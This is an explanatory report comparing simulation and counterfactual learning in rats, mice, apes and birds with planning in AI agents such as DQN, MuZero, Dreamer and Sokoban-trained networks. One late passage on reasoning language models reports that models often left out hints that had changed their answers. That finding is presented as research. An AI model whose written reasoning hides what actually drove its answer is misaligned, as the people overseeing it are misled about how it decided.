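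A contrast effect can't explain the rats' waiting. It would make a poor offer seem even worse after a good one, so rats should refuse it more often, but they accepted it more often. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, which used virtual versions of the task, reports that people, unlike the rats, were less likely to accept a poor offer after skipping a good one, as a contrast effect predicts. People can certainly feel regret, so a greater willingness to wait can't be a reliable sign of it.

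Hunger could explain the difference from the same-offers control, in which the rat had just eaten, but not why rats in the same-actions control ate at their normal speed after also going without food at the previous spoke.

A bigger problem is that the rats chose when to make their mistakes. A rat might skip cherry with a short wait because it wants banana more at that moment. It would then wait longer for banana and eat it eagerly, without any regret. The rats' waiting limits did not change over a session, which is evidence against large changes in preference, but brief changes might not show up in an average limit. Momentary preference also doesn't explain the backward look.

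Even if the rats did feel something like regret, the tone had already indicated what they were turning down, so a rat only had to remember the tone and the flavour to know that it had missed cherry with an 8-second wait. *Brother Rat?*, an essay by Nedelisky (2014), notes that dozens of news outlets covered the finding as showing that rats feel regret. The researchers were more careful, describing their data as consistent with "something akin to human regret".

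The earlier maze experiment by Steiner and Redish comes closer to the strict sense, because nothing indicated the missed outcome. The rats had to discover whether food was always on the left, always on the right, or on alternating sides. Under all three rules, an empty feeder meant that the other side would have given food. When a rat reached an empty feeder, its orbitofrontal activity at first represented food at that feeder. After about two seconds, it became more like the activity that accompanied food on the other side. For example, cells that preferred the fruit pellets on the right fired more at the left feeder when it was empty than when it gave food.

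Here the activity represented the missed food. However, "the right side would have given food" and "go right next time" would look the same in these recordings, and the researchers suggest that the lasting signal at the second feeder may reflect planning. An expectation of reward on the next lap would be enough to explain that signal. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a maze in which the side that would have given food on one lap is reliably the wrong choice on the next.

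### Mice that stop changing their minds

Regret might also teach an animal to avoid the situations that cause it. Sweis and colleagues tested this with 31 mice, which earned all their food on Restaurant Row for 70 days. They divided each restaurant into an offer zone, where the tone sounded, and a wait zone, where the countdown began. A mouse that entered the wait zone could change its mind and leave, but it had then wasted time that it would have saved by skipping the offer.

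After quitting like this, mice were more likely to accept the next offer, decided faster and ate faster than after a skip that took the same amount of time. The rats showed much the same changes.

From day 18, waits ranged from 1 to 30 seconds. At first the mice earned much less food. By about day 32 they had made up the loss by running more laps, though they still accepted most offers and often quit waiting. Over the next five weeks they quit less and less, because they paused in the offer zone and turned down the long waits there. They did not earn more food, earn it faster or run fewer laps as a result, so Sweis and colleagues conclude that the mice were learning to avoid regret.

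The experiment is good evidence that mice find quitting unpleasant, but it doesn't show why. A model-free learner would behave the same way if quitting came with a small negative reward. Q-learning would then lower the value of entering, and after enough repetitions the learner would skip long waits. The slow change over several weeks fits this explanation well. The unpleasantness might come from comparing the wasted wait with an immediate skip, but it could equally come from frustration at not getting food.

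An experimenter could test this by cancelling some offers partway through the countdown. A mouse would lose the same time and food, but not through its own mistake. If it then rushed its next choice and meal in the same way, frustration would be enough to explain the results.

### Pellets that never came

Geoffrey Schoenbaum's group, whose work on dopamine and inferred value came up earlier, tested whether rats can estimate an outcome they have never received. The procedure is called over-expectation. *Neural correlates of two different types of extinction learning* describes a version of it:

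1. A sound comes with two grape pellets. On other trials, a light also comes with two grape pellets.
2. The sound and the light come together for the first time, still with two pellets.
3. The experimenters test how the rat responds to the sound.

A rat that adds up its expectations should expect 4 pellets in the second stage, although it has never received that many at once. It gets 2, so the prediction error is 2 − 4 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the sound falls from 2 to 1.8, and it keeps falling over further trials even though the rat has never received fewer than 2 pellets after the sound.

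Takahashi, Chang and colleagues (2013) found in *Neural Estimates of Imagined Outcomes in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Drive Behavior* that single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected new estimates of imagined outcomes. The strength of this activity predicted both the rats' behaviour and how much they learned. When the researchers inhibited orbitofrontal neurons at specific times, the learning disappeared.

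Adding two stored values does not require imagining an outcome, although the title refers to imagined outcomes. Standard model-free rules add the stored values of all the cues present, and they also give an error of −2. The best evidence that more is involved is indirect. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* reports that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex when a response requires inference, but not when they can rely on experienced outcomes. If the sum used only stored values, the inhibition should not have disrupted it. The same paper reports that stimulating an orbitofrontal network in people disrupts choices based on inferred outcomes but not those based on experienced ones.

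Over-expectation also involves no alternative action, because the pellets arrive whatever the rat does. It shows that a rat can learn from the absence of an outcome it had never received, an ability an animal would need to reason about missed outcomes. Researchers can test imagination more directly in people. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025), volunteers imagined meeting acquaintances, and this alone changed whom they preferred.

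### Two exits and two hands

To represent what would have happened, an animal must be able to consider two outcomes that can't both occur. Psychologists have tested this in apes and monkeys by looking at how they prepare for the future. In the forked-tube task, an experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of the two exits. An animal that covers both exits always catches the reward, while one that covers a single exit catches it half the time.

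Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) summarise results from their own and others' studies in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) gave elephants a task that they could solve by scooping the trunk under both exits.

| Task | Animals | Prepared for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
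| Forked tube | 5 chimpanzees | 3 at least once, none consistently |
| Forked tube | 5 orangutans | 1 at least once, not consistently |
| Forked tube | 4 monkeys | 1 capuchin at least once, not consistently |
| Forked tube | 12 Asian elephants | 8 at least once, 1 fairly consistently |
| Two separate tubes, reward in only one | chimpanzees | 3.4% of trials |
| Two separate tubes, reward in both | chimpanzees | 24.4% of trials |
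| Two platforms, only one under threat | 16 chimpanzees | 49% of trials |
| Two platforms, either might be hit | 16 chimpanzees | 72% of trials |

Children usually start to cover both exits reliably between the ages of 3 and 5. The one successful elephant first covered both exits after 205 trials and then did so on 46% of her remaining solo trials, so she may have learned it by trial and error.

Failure on this task is hard to interpret. Turan-Kucuk and Kibbe (2024) point out that the subject has to represent the possible actions as well as the possible outcomes. An ape might know that the grape could come out of either side and not think of using both hands. *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) reports that chimpanzees covered both exits seven times as often when the tubes were separate and a reward was certain to come out of each. Redshaw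 and Suddendorf conclude that the difficulty is at least partly mental and not only physical. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in 3-year-old children. But even with both rewards certain, chimpanzees covered both exits only 24.4% of the time, so the action itself does seem awkward for them.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues first trained chimpanzees to hold a tilting platform steady so that a falling stone wouldn't tip food off it. Each ape then saw food on two platforms, and the stone fell through either a single tube above one platform or a forked tube above both. The apes held both platforms on 72% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the single tube.

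Redshaw and Suddendorf object that the apes often held both platforms when only one was in danger, so the action need not reflect an analysis of possibilities. They also suggest that the forked tube drew attention to both pieces of food. An ape that wants both pieces will protect both, even if it doesn't understand that the stone can hit only one.

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accept in their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, that the second tube exit may have drawn attention. But they point to an earlier experiment without this flaw, in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found a reward in the first box. An ape that wanted whatever was in both boxes would have kept looking. Engelmann et al. (2021) also argued that chimpanzees reason about what could be the case as well as what is.

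The reply also reports a failure in the cup task, which typically has one grape under a single cup and another under one of two other cups. The single cup always holds a grape, and each of the others holds one half the time. The chimpanzees' choices did not show that they understood this, whereas children pass by the age of 5. This failure seems more informative than the forked-tube result, because the ape only has to pick a cup.

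Success would not prove that an animal has a concept of possibility either. The animal could succeed by matching one hand to each exit, or by treating "maybe left" and "maybe right" as separate facts without grasping that one excludes the other. Redshaw and Suddendorf acknowledge that the same problem applies to their own results with children. They suggest that animals may represent alternatives without representing how they are related, and cite recordings in which the rat hippocampus represented one arm of a maze and then the other. Both sides agree that no single task can settle the matter. Engelmann and colleagues propose that researchers who disagree should design the next experiments together and decide beforehand what each result would mean.

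### Did it begin with the first mammals?

Bennett (2021) proposes in *Five Breakthroughs* that model-free learning arose in early vertebrates and model-based learning with the first mammals. On this view, vicarious trial and error and counterfactual learning both use the same new ability to simulate events that are not happening.

The proposal has to account for flexible behaviour in other vertebrates, so Bennett argues that some familiar tests do not require simulation. An animal could have a map and use it only to store which place to head for next from each location. It could also pass a devaluation test without a model if its state includes its own hunger, because the lever that produces a food would then have a different stored value when the animal is full of that food.

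The point about maps seems right. The point about devaluation is weaker, because a model-free learner can have a value for pressing the lever while the pellets disgust it only if it has pressed the lever in that condition before. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never done so, yet they pressed less in the test.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the proposal comes from birds. Hope and colleagues describe experiments in which members of the crow family stored food in a place where they had learned they would go hungry the next morning. The birds also stored food according to what they would want later, even when they currently wanted something else. The first result might occur because a bird learns to store food wherever it has been hungry, without representing the next morning. That wouldn't explain the second result, in which the bird acts against its present appetite.

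Bennett allows for such cases. An ability that arose in early mammals may also exist in other animals, because evolution often produces the same ability more than once. Finding it in crows therefore wouldn't refute the proposal on its own. But it would also fit the view that birds and mammals inherited the ability from a common ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. Tests on lizards, turtles and crocodiles would help to decide between these explanations. They descend from the same ancestor, so the ability should be widespread among them if it is that old.

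Most of the evidence for simulation in mammals comes from rodents and primates, which are fairly close relatives, so an ability they share could have arisen long after the first mammals. Testing opossums and platypuses, whose lineages split off much earlier, would be more informative. The bird experiments concern future needs, not missed outcomes, so they provide little evidence about when counterfactual learning arose. The evidence for counterfactual learning in rodents comes mainly from one laboratory, which recorded from four rats in each of its two experiments.

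## When does a learning machine gain from simulating?

Researchers have to infer from behaviour and brain activity whether a rat simulates anything, but engineers can build simulation into a learning machine or leave it out, then compare the scores. They have done this mostly with video games and board games, which have clear states, actions and rewards.

### Replaying stored experience

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a model-free learner that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2015. It learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. A table with an entry for every possible screen would be far too large, so DQN uses a neural network that takes in the latest images and outputs a value for each action. It repeats four steps:

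1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally a random one.
2. It stores what it saw, what it did, the reward and what it saw next.
3. It draws a small batch of stored steps at random.
4. It works out the Q-learning prediction error for each of them and adjusts the network to reduce the errors.

Engineers call this use of stored steps experience replay. The random order matters because successive screens are nearly identical. A network trained on them in order would adapt to the current part of the game and overwrite what it had learned about the rest. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49 games and scored above 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half. Performance fell severely without replay. Later agents score many times higher than DQN.

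DQN only reuses steps it has taken, so it doesn't simulate. Its replay corresponds best to the proposal that the hippocampus preserves memories and spreads value through them. Even so, a learner like this would pass the T-maze test from the start of the report, because its memory still contains an old step in which it turned right and reached the right end. Replaying that step after the feeding raises the value of the right turn, so it soon turns right. A stored record can substitute for a transition function as long as the surroundings stay the same. If the experimenter swapped the passages, the memory would hold contradictory steps, and the learner would train on both until the old ones dropped out of memory.

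Kumaran and Hassabis describe experience replay as inspired by neurobiology and compare it to the hippocampus reactivating recent experiences during rest. But Wittkuhn, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in minds and machines*, trace the technique to machine-learning work from 1991, three years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings from sleeping rats. They conclude that neuroscience and machine learning progressed largely in parallel. A rat's hippocampus also replays ordered paths at high speed, while DQN draws single steps in random order.

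### Searching with a learned model

Programs that beat human champions at chess and Go looked ahead through possible moves, but their designers gave them the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which has to learn its own model. MuZero turns what it sees into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. One learned function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and predicts its value and which actions look promising. MuZero uses them as follows:

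1. It turns the current position or screen into a hidden state.
2. It simulates many sequences of actions from there, favouring promising actions and ones it has rarely tried. Where a sequence stops, it uses the predicted value of the last hidden state.
3. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, it chooses among the actions according to how often the search tried each one.
4. Later it takes stored games and runs its model five steps ahead along the moves it actually made. It adjusts the model so that its predictions match the rewards it received, the results that followed and the choices the search made.

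MuZero's planning is the closest machine counterpart to the idea that a rat at a fork looks along each arm before choosing. But MuZero's designers built on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for board games, and on other research on computer planning, not on recordings from rats.

The table shows agents' median scores across 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

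| Experience per game | MuZero | Best model-free agent in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million frames | 731% | 431% |
| 20 billion frames for MuZero, 37.5 billion for its rival | 2,041% | 1,921% |

At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames is about 39 days of play and 20 billion is more than ten years. MuZero scored 70% higher than its rival with the smaller amount and 6% higher with the larger, although the rival had nearly twice as much experience in the second comparison. The version of MuZero in the first row also used a kind of replay, searching old games again with its latest model. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, reached a median score of 109% after two hours of play per game.

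The agents in the table differ in more than their use of a model. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison on one game, Ms. Pac-Man, training a network similar to MuZero's by Q-learning, without search. This network learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

Search seems to help mainly by improving what the network learns. After training, MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, which meant following its learned policy, and extra simulations stopped helping at around 100. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), which removed or altered parts of MuZero one at a time, similarly found that in most settings search was most useful for producing training targets and more informative experience. Simple, shallow search often did as well as complex search, and searching after training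 helped only slightly with unfamiliar situations. In Go, however, longer searches continued to make MuZero stronger.

### Practising inside the model

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, simulate only in order to train:

1. The agent plays and stores its experience, as DQN does.
2. It trains a model on the stored sequences. The model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game goes on.
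3. Starting from stored moments, the agent simulates about 15 steps ahead in these codes, choosing actions with its current policy.
4. It uses the simulated steps to improve its value estimates and its policy.
5. In the real game it follows the policy directly, without searching.

Dreamer extends Dyna, an algorithm from computer science that trains stored values on simulated experience. Dreamer's offline practice is the closest match to the view that replay prepares an animal for later choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this kind of practice, "latent imagination", as one of several uses of a learned model, along with Dyna-style updates and short rollouts.

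The third version of Dreamer, published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human examples. Collecting them requires a long series of steps with little reward on the way. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, practised inside a model that it had learned from recordings of people playing. It then collected diamonds in the real game without having trained there, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. A robot or a medical system could benefit from the same approach, because mistakes during real practice could cause damage or injury.

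Some engineers copy rats directly. *An Improved Dyna-Q Algorithm Inspired by the Forward Prediction Mechanism* (Huang, Zhang and Ruan, 2024) describes a simulated robot that uses a version of vicarious trial and error. At a choice point, the robot looks along one path and then another, and how far it looks depends on how certain it is. In simulated mazes, it learned faster than ordinary Dyna and a standard model-free method. The simulated robot in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues, 2026) uses reverse replay. When it first reaches a goal, it replays its route backwards and gives more credit to places nearer the goal. However, the paper's comparison tested the benefit of maps at several scales, so it doesn't show how much the replay contributed.

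### How errors build up

A learned model makes mistakes, and each simulated step starts from the result of the last one. If a model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time, a 10-step rollout is entirely correct 60% of the time, a 20-step rollout 36% and a 50-step rollout 8%.

The simplest remedy is to stop early and use a stored value for the rest. Suppose each simulated step adds 0.05 to the error in the estimate, the discount is 0.9 and the stored values are off by E. After k steps the error is at most

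> 0.05 k + 0.9ᵏ E

because discounting shrinks the error in the value at the end.

| Steps simulated | Error if stored values are off by 1 | Error if stored values are off by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

When a learner's stored values are poor, looking seven steps ahead is best, and looking 20 steps ahead is worse than not simulating. When the stored values are better, looking ahead never reduces the error. A learner should therefore simulate less as its stored values improve, much as rats hesitate less with practice.

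MuZero and Dreamer both end their rollouts with a value estimate. One theory holds that people think ahead in a similar way, combining a short search with a stored value. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) call this "plan-until-habit" in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. The theory explains why people look less far ahead under time pressure, and why goal-directed behaviour gradually becomes habitual during training.

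Another remedy is to predict less. A model that predicts every pixel uses most of its capacity for details that don't affect the score, such as the background. MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. In Go, MuZero matched a program that was given the exact rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

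But a model that predicts only what matters for reward can miss information that becomes useful later. In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, one group of rats wandered a maze for ten days without finding food there, and could use what they had learned after one meal. A model that learned only to predict reward, value and policy would have had almost nothing to learn in those ten days, because every reward was zero. Dreamer's model also learns to reconstruct what the agent sees, so it could learn the layout. The best choice depends on whether the rewards might change.

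### Learning from moves not made

MuZero was built for games with no hidden information, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it doesn't directly address games such as poker. The standard method for those games is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The regret for a move is what that move would have earned minus what the player's current mix of moves earns on average. The player adds up each move's regrets over many rounds, then chooses each move with probability proportional to its total, ignoring moves with negative totals.

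In the rock-paper-scissors game that Abe and Lee's monkeys played, a win earned 2 drops of juice with rock, 3 with paper and 4 with scissors, a tie earned 1 and a loss earned nothing. Suppose a player starts by choosing each move a third of the time, and the opponent plays paper. The player's average payoff is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 1.67 drops.

| Move | Payoff against paper | Regret | Share in the next round |
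|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1.67 | 0% |
| Paper | 1 | −0.67 | 0% |
| Scissors | 4 | +2.33 | 100% |

If the opponent responds with rock, scissors earns 0, while rock would have earned 1 and paper 3. Adding these regrets gives totals of −0.67 for rock, 2.33 for paper and 2.33 for scissors, so the player mixes paper and scissors equally. The mix swings from round to round, but if the opponent learns in the same way and tries to keep the player's payoff low, the player's average mix over many rounds approaches half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, the defence that guarantees 1.25 drops a round.

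Poker has a vast number of decision points, and the algorithm keeps separate regrets for each. It weights them by how likely the cards and the opponent's play would be to reach that point if the player always chose the actions toward it. The method is called counterfactual because of this assumption.

Unlike the monkeys, the algorithm in its basic form works out the missed payoffs from the rules, the ability hardest to demonstrate in animals. But its designers supplied the rules, so it doesn't show how a learner could acquire the knowledge needed for such reasoning.

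### Can planning arise from reward training alone?

All the planners described so far have simulation built in. A network that learns only from reward might learn to simulate on its own, and researchers have looked for this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained on Sokoban with model-free learning for 250 million steps. It had no separate world model or search procedure, but it ran three rounds of internal computation before each move. Such networks solve more levels when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

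The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity for each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the classifiers predicted its later actions more accurately.

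In 200 specially designed levels, the player could take a short path or a longer one, and the network normally took the short one. When the researchers altered activity in the last layer to represent the longer path, the network took that path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after a random change of similar size. In another 200 levels, they steered a box along a longer route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The box result was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2%.

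Akam and colleagues showed that a well-tuned habit can look like planning, so these interventions are much better evidence of planning than the network's success at the game. No study of awake replay has made equivalent interventions.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a similar network does this. Some connections encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a transition function. These connections extend a planned route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form.

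Sokoban may be an especially favourable case because the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which makes it easier to represent a route as a line of neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a differently built network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

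The evidence from freer settings is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free networks to survive in a virtual landscape with patchy food, water and predators. The networks explored widely at first, then returned directly to places where they had found food, even in landscapes they had never seen. But returning to a remembered place does not require simulating the route. Networks also trained to predict their own position did better in large landscapes than those trained on reward alone.

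"Model-free" therefore describes how a learner trains, not what it ends up knowing. In animals too, if dopamine delivers a model-free teaching signal, the networks it trains could still learn to plan, so evidence for that signal does not count against simulation.

### Must a capable agent contain a model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate transition function, whatever its design or training. This points against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

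The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose action a leads from state s to state s′ 80% of the time, and an outsider wants to discover this from the agent's choices alone. The outsider sets a goal that the agent can meet in one of two ways:

- start with one action, then try a in state s ten times and reach s′ at most k times;
- start with a different action, then try a in state s ten times and reach s′ more than k times.

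The agent's first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. For k = 7, the chance of reaching s′ at most seven times is 32%, so a perfect agent bets on more than seven. For k = 8, the chance of reaching it at most eight times is 62%, so the agent bets on at most eight. An observer can infer the 80% transition probability from this switch at 8 out of 10. If an agent bets well on every such question, its transition probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour.

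Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a margin of error. Let p be the true probability, n the largest number of subgoals in a goal and δ the agent's allowed shortfall, so that it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The estimate is then wrong by at most

> √( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.30 for goals with five subgoals and 0.09 for goals with 50. An agent that can only achieve short goals might therefore know very little about its surroundings.

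The theorem assumes an agent that can take on many different goals in a finite, fully visible world, where every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. It doesn't apply to an agent that has learned one game with one kind of score, so it doesn't rule out that such an agent relies on simple habits. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no such model.

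Researchers tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the theorem's conditions because they failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transitions with a low average error.

Two follow-up papers examine these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can only partly see, and requires success at fewer goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the demand for equally good performance everywhere. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choice depends only on its current state and goal falls below any fixed standard if the goals are long enough. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible performance on each subgoal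 achieves only about 37% on a chain of 100.

This limits how many real agents meet the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to goals up to a fixed length. Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. For the 80% transition above, with 50 subgoals and δ = 0.1, their margin of error is 0.03. But their procedure uses the true probability to check the agent, so it can confirm what an agent knows but can't discover an unknown fact about the world.

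The good-regulator theorem of 1970 is often summarised as proving that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) presents the theorem as the classical forerunner of the newer work. Richens and colleagues think the theorem shows much less than that, because a policy that always takes the same action could count as a "model" under its definition.

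Richens and colleagues make clear that the newer theorem doesn't show that agents simulate. An agent could store a separate table of action values for every goal and never look ahead. Its choices across all the goals would still reveal the transitions, so it would contain a model in the theorem's sense without using one as a model-based learner does. For animals, the theorem implies that a rat able to reach any place from any other, by whatever route is open, must have information about the layout somewhere in its brain. The recordings address the separate question of whether the rat runs through that information before moving.

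### Language models that reason before answering

Leading language models now often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When that reasoning works through the consequences of a possible move or a line of proof, it serves the same purpose as a rollout, and the model uses the result immediately.

Part of this ability comes from reward training. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025, rewarded it for correct answers and found that it began to stop and correct itself. Bush and colleagues compare this to the way their Sokoban network revised its routes. But a language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing, including written plans, before reward training begins, so it is a poorer test than the Sokoban network of whether reward alone can produce planning.

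Language models can also plan ahead without writing anything down. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it often represented a possible rhyme before starting the second line. When they suppressed the representation of that word or replaced it with another, the model wrote a different line that led up to the new ending. This is good evidence that the model planned a few words ahead, and it comes from the same kind of intervention as the Sokoban evidence.

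A model's written reasoning is less reliable as a record of how it reached its answer. In another 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Similarly, a replayed sequence may not show how an animal made its choice. In both cases, changing the sequence and observing the choice is a better test than reading the sequence.

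### What animals suggest about design

A designer first has to decide when the machine should simulate. MuZero runs the same number of simulations before every move in a given kind of game, however obvious the move. Rats hesitate most when they know the options but haven't settled on one. The error calculation also favors simulating selectively, since simulation helps most when stored values are poor and the model is good. Huang and colleagues' robot adjusts its search in this way. Jensen and colleagues' network learned from reward when a rollout was worth the time. A fixed budget of simulations is simpler, and the waste hardly matters if computing power is plentiful, but a robot that must act quickly doesn't have time for it.

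Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate not only while deciding but also when a reward arrives and during rest. A machine could do most of its simulated practice while idle, and search at decision time only in situations that its practice did not cover.

Choosing what to simulate is harder. DQN replays stored steps at random, which is a safe default because it keeps old experience in use. Later versions prefer steps with large prediction errors, a rule that also fitted the choices of Roscow and colleagues' rats. The gain-times-need theory would narrow the selection further, to updates that improve upcoming choices. But rats also replayed neglected maze arms, which suggests that usefulness for the current goal shouldn't be the only criterion. A learner that practises only what serves its current goal may forget the rest, and that matters if its goals can change. The practical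 compromise is to mix useful steps with some neglected ones, though we can't get the proportions from the animal evidence.

The last decision is whether to use simulation for acting or for training. The evidence on replay favours training, as do the experiments on MuZero in Atari. A machine trained in simulation can act quickly afterwards, but its policy will be out of date if the world changes. If the model is accurate, searching at the moment of choice can use new information as soon as the model has learned it, but it slows every decision. A warehouse robot could therefore train overnight on simulated routes and search only when it meets a blocked aisle.
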